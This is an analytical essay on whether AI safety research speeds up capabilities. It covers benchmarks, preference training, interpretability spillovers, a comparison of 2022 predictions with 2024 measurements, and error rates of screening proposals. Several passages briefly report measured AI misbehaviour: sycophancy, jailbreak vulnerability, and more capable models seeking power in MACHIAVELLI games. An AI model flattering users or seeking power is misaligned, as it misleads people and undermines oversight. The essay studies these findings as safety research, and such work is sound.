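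To find out how much a benchmark speeds up progress on a skill, researchers would have to compare skills that have a popular public benchmark with similar skills that don't. No one seems to have done this. The available cases suggest that a benchmark speeds up progress most when it supplies many problems with checkable answers, as MATH did. GPQA has too few questions to be very useful as training data, so its main effect was probably on what companies chose to compete over and advertise.

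The screens give inconsistent results for benchmarks. A new benchmark doesn't change any model, so there is no safety gain to compare with a capability gain. Testing for overlap with capabilities would flag GPQA, which has a capabilities correlation of 77.7%, and almost certainly Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning. A reviewer who looked only at the topic would probably approve GPQA, because it was made for research on scalable oversight, which is a safety problem. The x-risk sheet also has a box for projects that help research on general goals such as reasoning, and a strict reader would tick it for both benchmarks. Companies want hard tests to show off their models, but they can make their own, so each benchmark's counterfactual effect may be small.

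### Thinking step by step

Kojima and colleagues (2022) found that language models solve many more problems if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step". On one set of arithmetic problems, the phrase raised an InstructGPT model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. This wasn't safety research, but the LessWrong critic who objects to improving alignment-related skills cites it as a minor trick that helped lead to reasoning models.

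The defender of that work considers it an exception to the rule that narrow training doesn't generalize far, and accepts that training models to follow instructions is another. A commenter added that one famous success is weak evidence of how often narrow techniques generalize.

The phrase also deserves less credit for reasoning models than the story suggests. Other researchers had already shown in 2021 and early 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and developers would probably have trained models to do so even if nobody had discovered the phrase. The example still shows that a technique can work on many more tasks than the one researchers first try it on, which is hard to predict from a proposal.

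### The cases and the screens

The table shows the verdicts a reviewer might have reached by applying each screen before the project started. The first column of verdicts instead uses the finished results, because that screen can't be applied without them. "Flag" means the project might advance capabilities.

| Project | Safety compared with general performance | Benchmark overlap | Topic and method | Demand from companies | Likely counterfactual effect on capabilities |
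|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, 2017 | Unclear: no safety metric | Flag: game scores measure capability | Flag: sequential decision-making | Unclear: useful, but many thought it impractical | Days to weeks, disputed |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Pass on public tests, flag on human ratings | Flag: truthful and informative answers | Flag: helpfulness, following instructions | Flag | Weeks, disputed, mostly through ChatGPT |
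| Process supervision, 2023 | Flag: capability rose, safety not measured | Flag: mathematics | Flag: reasoning | Flag | Probably small, role in o1 unknown |
| GPQA, 2023 | Does not apply | Flag | Pass on topic, flag on a strict reading | Flag | Unknown, probably small |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | Does not apply | Flag, almost certainly | Flag on a strict reading | Flag | Unknown |

Comparing safety with general performance was the most misleading method, because InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several public tests but was far more useful. The demand question could have missed human feedback in 2017, when few people saw a commercial use for it. The x-risk sheet's list of general goals caught every project because it was so broad.

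The table can't show how often a screen is wrong. These projects are famous because people believe they advanced capabilities, so a screen that flagged every proposal would get a perfect record on them. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed projects would advance capabilities, and a screen flags all 10 along with 60 of the others. It misses none, but 60 of its 70 warnings are false alarms. Measuring how often warnings are false would require a list of projects chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, including the many that had no visible effect on capabilities.

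## How well predictions of capability gains have held up

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside predicted how each of 12 areas of safety research was related to general capabilities. Two years later, Hendrycks and other researchers measured how closely benchmarks in several of those areas track general capability. People remember preference training and similar cases because they seem to have advanced capabilities, but Hendrycks and Woodside made their predictions before these measurements existed, so the results could show that they were wrong.

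For each area, they predicted whether more capable models would do better at it, and whether work on it would make models more capable. In machine ethics, for example, they expected models that understand the world better to understand morality better too. But they thought researchers could easily work on machine ethics without making models more capable.

Ren and colleagues measured capabilities correlations, which compare how models rank on a safety benchmark with how they rank on general capability. These correlations test whether more capable models do better on the benchmark, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a project will make models more capable. Even when the two scores are correlated, a project could raise a model's safety score without raising its general capability.

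### Predictions from 2022 and measurements from 2024

In the last column, a positive correlation means that more capable models tend to be safer.

| Area | 2022: would more capable models do better? | 2022: would the work make models more capable? | 2024: correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Barely | Mostly not, except for adversarial text written by people | Fixed sets of hard examples: 81.5% (text), 97.9% (images). Jailbreaks: −28.4% to −42.8%. Computed attacks on images: −41.8% |
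| Calibration | Often, but some training methods make it worse | Not by default | 20.1% (RMS calibration error), 95.5% (Brier score) |
| Machine ethics | Yes, at understanding morality | Not if researchers avoid task preferences | 82.2% (ETHICS), −49.9% (MACHIAVELLI) |
| Honesty | Little evidence that they would, and they might do worse | Much easier to avoid than with truthfulness | No direct test. Nearest: −66.8% (sycophancy), 81.2% (TruthfulQA) |

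The predictions about calibration held up best. Hendrycks and Woodside warned researchers not to rely on the Brier score because it mixes calibration with accuracy, and the 2024 results support this. But this was easy to predict, since other researchers had already published the formula that splits the score into two parts. Hendrycks and Woodside also expected some methods of improving models to harm calibration. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

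The prediction that capability would barely help with adversarial robustness was half right. More capable models did slightly worse against jailbreaks, and more accurate classifiers did slightly worse against computed attacks. But more capable models did much better on ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time, and more accurate classifiers did much better on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult. Ren and colleagues think both sets may have measured something separate from capability in older models, which would mean that a correct prediction can go out of date as models change.

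Another benchmark, AdvGLUE, adds typos, misleading rewording and other attacks to ordinary language questions. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so adding the attacks did not separate robustness from general ability.

The results for machine ethics fit the predictions less well. Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended the area because researchers could easily avoid advancing capabilities while working on it, yet scores on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, were strongly correlated with capability. On MACHIAVELLI, which tests behaviour in text adventure games, more capable models tended to behave worse.

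The ETHICS result confirms Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that more capable models understand morality better. It doesn't show whether a project on moral understanding would make a model more capable, so that prediction is still untested. The MACHIAVELLI result supports their expectation that it would become harder to keep models from seeking power as the models became more capable. In its games, the correlation between capability and avoiding power was −46.1%. Later studies found correlations closer to zero for other harmful choices, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

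The prediction about honesty is the hardest to check because Ren and colleagues had no benchmark that compares a model's statements with what it internally represents as true. The sycophancy results fit the prediction that capable models might be less honest, but a model may repeat a user's opinion because it has been persuaded, which isn't dishonest. TruthfulQA is also a limited check because it mostly tests knowledge.

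Later research allows a rough check of predictions in two other areas. Hendrycks and Woodside expected that anomaly detection would improve somewhat with capability, but that some training methods that make classifiers more accurate would make it worse. Krumpl and colleagues found roughly that pattern in 2026. The suggestion that philosophical reasoning is separate from raw intelligence has held up less well, since scores on Cooper and colleagues' index of conceptual reasoning have risen steadily with newer models.

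### Whether intuition is a poor guide

Ren and colleagues concluded from their results that intuitive arguments are a poor way to predict correlations. For several topics, they listed plausible arguments on both sides and showed that the data supported only some of them. The arguments included claims that smarter AI systems will be more moral and that they will automatically resist adversarial attacks.

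The results from Ren and colleagues show that a plausible argument can be wrong, but they aren't a fair test of how well experts predict. The researchers wrote the arguments for both sides, so some were bound to fail. In a fair test, experts would write down a predicted correlation for each benchmark before anyone measured it.

One of their intuitions has also held up fairly well. They suggested that tests of moral knowledge measure capability while tests of behaviour often don't, but warned readers never to rely on this distinction without measuring. In the later studies, the main score for recognising unsafe behaviour still closely followed capability, while scores for avoiding harmful choices did not.

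Researchers can check a predicted effect on capabilities more directly by training a model on the safety task and measuring what else improves. When Damani and colleagues trained for calibration, accuracy differed only slightly from what ordinary reasoning training produced. This roughly fits the prediction that calibration research leaves capabilities unchanged, but it is only one project.

### The warning about interpretability

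Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that research on transparency, which includes interpretability, was having no effect on capabilities research. By the end of that year, interpretability research had informed the design of H3, a language model architecture.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered how interpretability research might advance capabilities in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. A finding might directly show how to improve a model, or it might give capabilities researchers an idea. Interpretability tools might also let developers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers that credited Anthropic's interpretability research, but of no case in which making a network easier to interpret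 had also made it more capable.

They expected the risk to grow as the field improved, because a tool that explains a model better should be more useful both for aligning it and for making it more powerful. They suggested sharing the riskiest findings with a small trusted group first and publishing safer work widely. They also thought a few findings matter far more than all the rest, so a researcher who publishes five minor results without causing harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

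Commenters disagreed about how reassuring interpretability's record was. One saw no evidence that interpretability was especially useful for capabilities, and argued that publishing helps safety on balance because so few people work on interpretability compared with capabilities. Another replied that interpretability had few side effects only because it didn't work well yet. This second commenter wanted to understand AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, well enough to write its method by hand as an ordinary program. Understanding at that level would probably help developers build better systems, and it might take years after publication to find out which insights had helped.

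Two of the commenters nearly set up a test. They discussed asking machine learning engineers what others should read to become better engineers, and offered odds on whether work by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah would make the top ten. The survey would show whether engineers value his work, but not whether it has improved any model.

### What came of H3 and Hyena

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also describes Hyena, a model design that built on H3. Hyena's creators thanked several interpretability researchers for inspiration. The post predicted that the H3 and Hyena papers wouldn't bring powerful AI much closer and that designs of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art.

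This line of work is now a partial counterexample to a commenter's claim, made in response to the case study, that no capability advance inspired by interpretability had survived as models grew. In December 2023 Albert Gu and H3 co-designer Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state space model whose basic building block combines H3 with a standard type of network layer. They tested it on a puzzle taken from interpretability research. Most of IBM's Granite 4.0 language models, released in October 2025, consist mainly of layers from Mamba's successor, with some attention layers.

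The H3 architecture only partly confirms the prediction that interpretability research would advance capabilities, because interpretability contributed a small part of the idea. Researchers had used recall puzzles to test neural networks since at least 2014, so H3's designers might have found the weakness in older state space models anyway. Interpretability's counterfactual effect on capabilities could therefore be close to zero, even though companies now use the design.

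Another commenter on the case study proposed that interpretability research aimed at models' values is safer than broad research into how models work. The commenter argued that broad research, such as Anthropic's, had mostly helped capabilities researchers, while research on values had produced a new way to steer models' behaviour. But someone else pointed out that a broad study of a model trained on the board game Othello had inspired another steering technique. There are too few examples to tell whether the proposed rule works.

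### More recent evidence

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". One example is research on attention sinks, words that receive a lot of a model's attention despite carrying little meaning. Another is research on outlier values, a few internal numbers that are far larger than the rest and make it harder to run a model with less memory.

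If these improvements count, the prediction that interpretability wouldn't affect capabilities was badly wrong. According to the essay, though, some of this research may have been informal experiments guided by intuition, unlike the structured analysis most common in interpretability. Much of it may also have come from people who were trying to make models cheaper or better. Their successes show that understanding models can improve them, but those successes aren't side effects of safety projects.

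The essay encourages researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, but Hobbhahn and Chan treated such improvements as a risk. If the field follows the essay's advice, reviewers will have to judge some interpretability projects as capability research.

Published work also gives an incomplete picture of how companies use interpretability, because a company that used a finding to improve its models would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Some companies that train leading models employ people who know the research well. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems.

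Interpretability has sometimes given capabilities researchers useful ideas, as the mild version of the warning predicted. The public evidence doesn't show that safety-motivated interpretability has sped up AI progress by much. The prediction of large gains depended on researchers understanding models far better than they did in 2023, so small effects since then are only weak evidence against it.

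### How well experts agree about proposals

When reviewers disagree about a proposal's externalities, they can't all be right. A study of how reviewers judge the quality of safety research gives some idea of how much they might disagree about externalities. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

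Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. Suppose every pair of proposals has a right answer, and each researcher has the same chance a of finding it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they agree is:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% then means each researcher is right about 62% of the time. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree this often while being right less often.

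Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. But agreement was 68% when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points and limiting how often each proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

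The 77% figure applies to pairs that the researchers chose because one proposal seemed clearly better. A funder also has to judge close cases, where agreement is probably lower.

AI models did worse than the experts. Claude Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as chance. Those two were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

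The researchers and the models might both have done better under other conditions. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and suspected that the models had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A funder's reviewers can spend hours on a proposal and look up earlier work.

TASTE measured the quality of research, and its scoring form didn't ask about effects on capabilities. Reviewers might agree more about those effects than about quality, because they can compare a project's topic with a list of general capabilities, as the x-risk sheet asks them to. They might also agree less, because they would have to predict what other people will do with the results.

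The reasons for disagreement suggest that externalities would be hard to judge. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. To tell whether a safety technique would also improve other skills, a reviewer needs to predict how well it will generalise. Another 17% of disagreements came from a researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reader could often correct.

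### What the error rates would mean

Even a fairly accurate screen gives mostly false alarms if large capabilities externalities are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects would have large externalities. A screen that catches 70% of these flags 35 and misses 15. If it also flags 20% of the other 950 projects, that adds 190 false alarms. Only 35 of its 225 flags, or 16%, are then correct.

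The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of projects with large externalities, h is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the share of the other projects that it flags by mistake. The table shows how the result changes for 1,000 projects.

| Large externalities (p) | Caught (h) | Flagged by mistake (f) | Total flagged | Correct flags | Missed |
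|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 20% | 225 | 35 (16%) | 15 |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 235 | 45 (19%) | 5 |
| 5% | 70% | 4% | 73 | 35 (48%) | 15 |
| 20% | 70% | 20% | 300 | 140 (47%) | 60 |

Catching more of the harmful projects barely changes how likely a flag is to be correct, but reducing the share of harmless projects that get flagged from 20% to 4% triples the share of flags that are correct. A checklist as broad as the x-risk sheet's list of general goals tends to flag more harmless projects.

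A flag could still justify a closer look at a project. In the first row, a flag raises the chance of a large externality from 5% to 16%, while a pass lowers it to about 2%.

Rejecting all 225 flagged projects would be harder to justify. The funder would prevent 35 large externalities but lose 190 projects without them. Assuming the projects within each group matter equally, rejecting them all is worthwhile only if each project with a large externality does at least 5.4 times as much net harm as each of the others does good.

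The calculation also treats all large externalities as equal. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few findings matter far more than the rest, the number of misses is a poor measure of the harm. Suppose one of the 50 projects causes half of all the acceleration. A screen that catches each project 70% of the time would have a 30% chance of missing the project that causes half of the harm.

### A study that would measure the error rates

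To replace these assumptions with real figures, researchers would need a list of projects chosen before anyone knew their results, such as every safety project that several funders supported in a given year. Reviewers would apply each screen to the original proposals and record how likely they thought a large externality was. At least two reviewers would assess each proposal separately, so the study could also measure how often they agree.

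Some years later, other experts who had not seen those predictions would judge what happened. They could test each method's effect on general performance, trace its use in later models and interview developers. They would also have to estimate how soon someone else would have made the same advance. Otherwise, they would count every popular technique as a large externality, even if it had sped up AI by only a week.

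Citations would be a poor way to check these predictions, though an easier one, because a capability paper can cite safety research it didn't use, and a company can use safety research without publishing anything. *TastyBench* (2025) used the rate at which a paper gathers citations to judge whether AI models can pick good research projects, but the researchers suspected that this measure was flawed.

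The study would need to be large. If 5% of projects have large externalities, a sample of 200 would contain only about 10. A measured catch rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 28 points. With 1,000 projects, about 50 of which have large externalities, the margin would still be about 13 points. Researchers could save money by investigating every flagged project and only a random sample of the others, as long as they corrected for the sampling when calculating the rates.

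Researchers could test predictions of capability gains sooner by asking reviewers to judge old proposals. But many reviewers would recognise projects such as preference training and already know how they turned out. AI reviewers would have the same problem if their training data included later accounts of the projects.

No one appears to have run such a study. The comparison of the 2022 predictions with the 2024 measurements covers broad areas, not individual projects, and it mostly tests whether capability improves safety scores. The projects that NSF funded through its 2023 programme would be a useful start, because reviewers selected them before the results were known. However, NSF excluded work that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, so few of these projects may have large externalities. Researchers would also need projects from funders without that rule.
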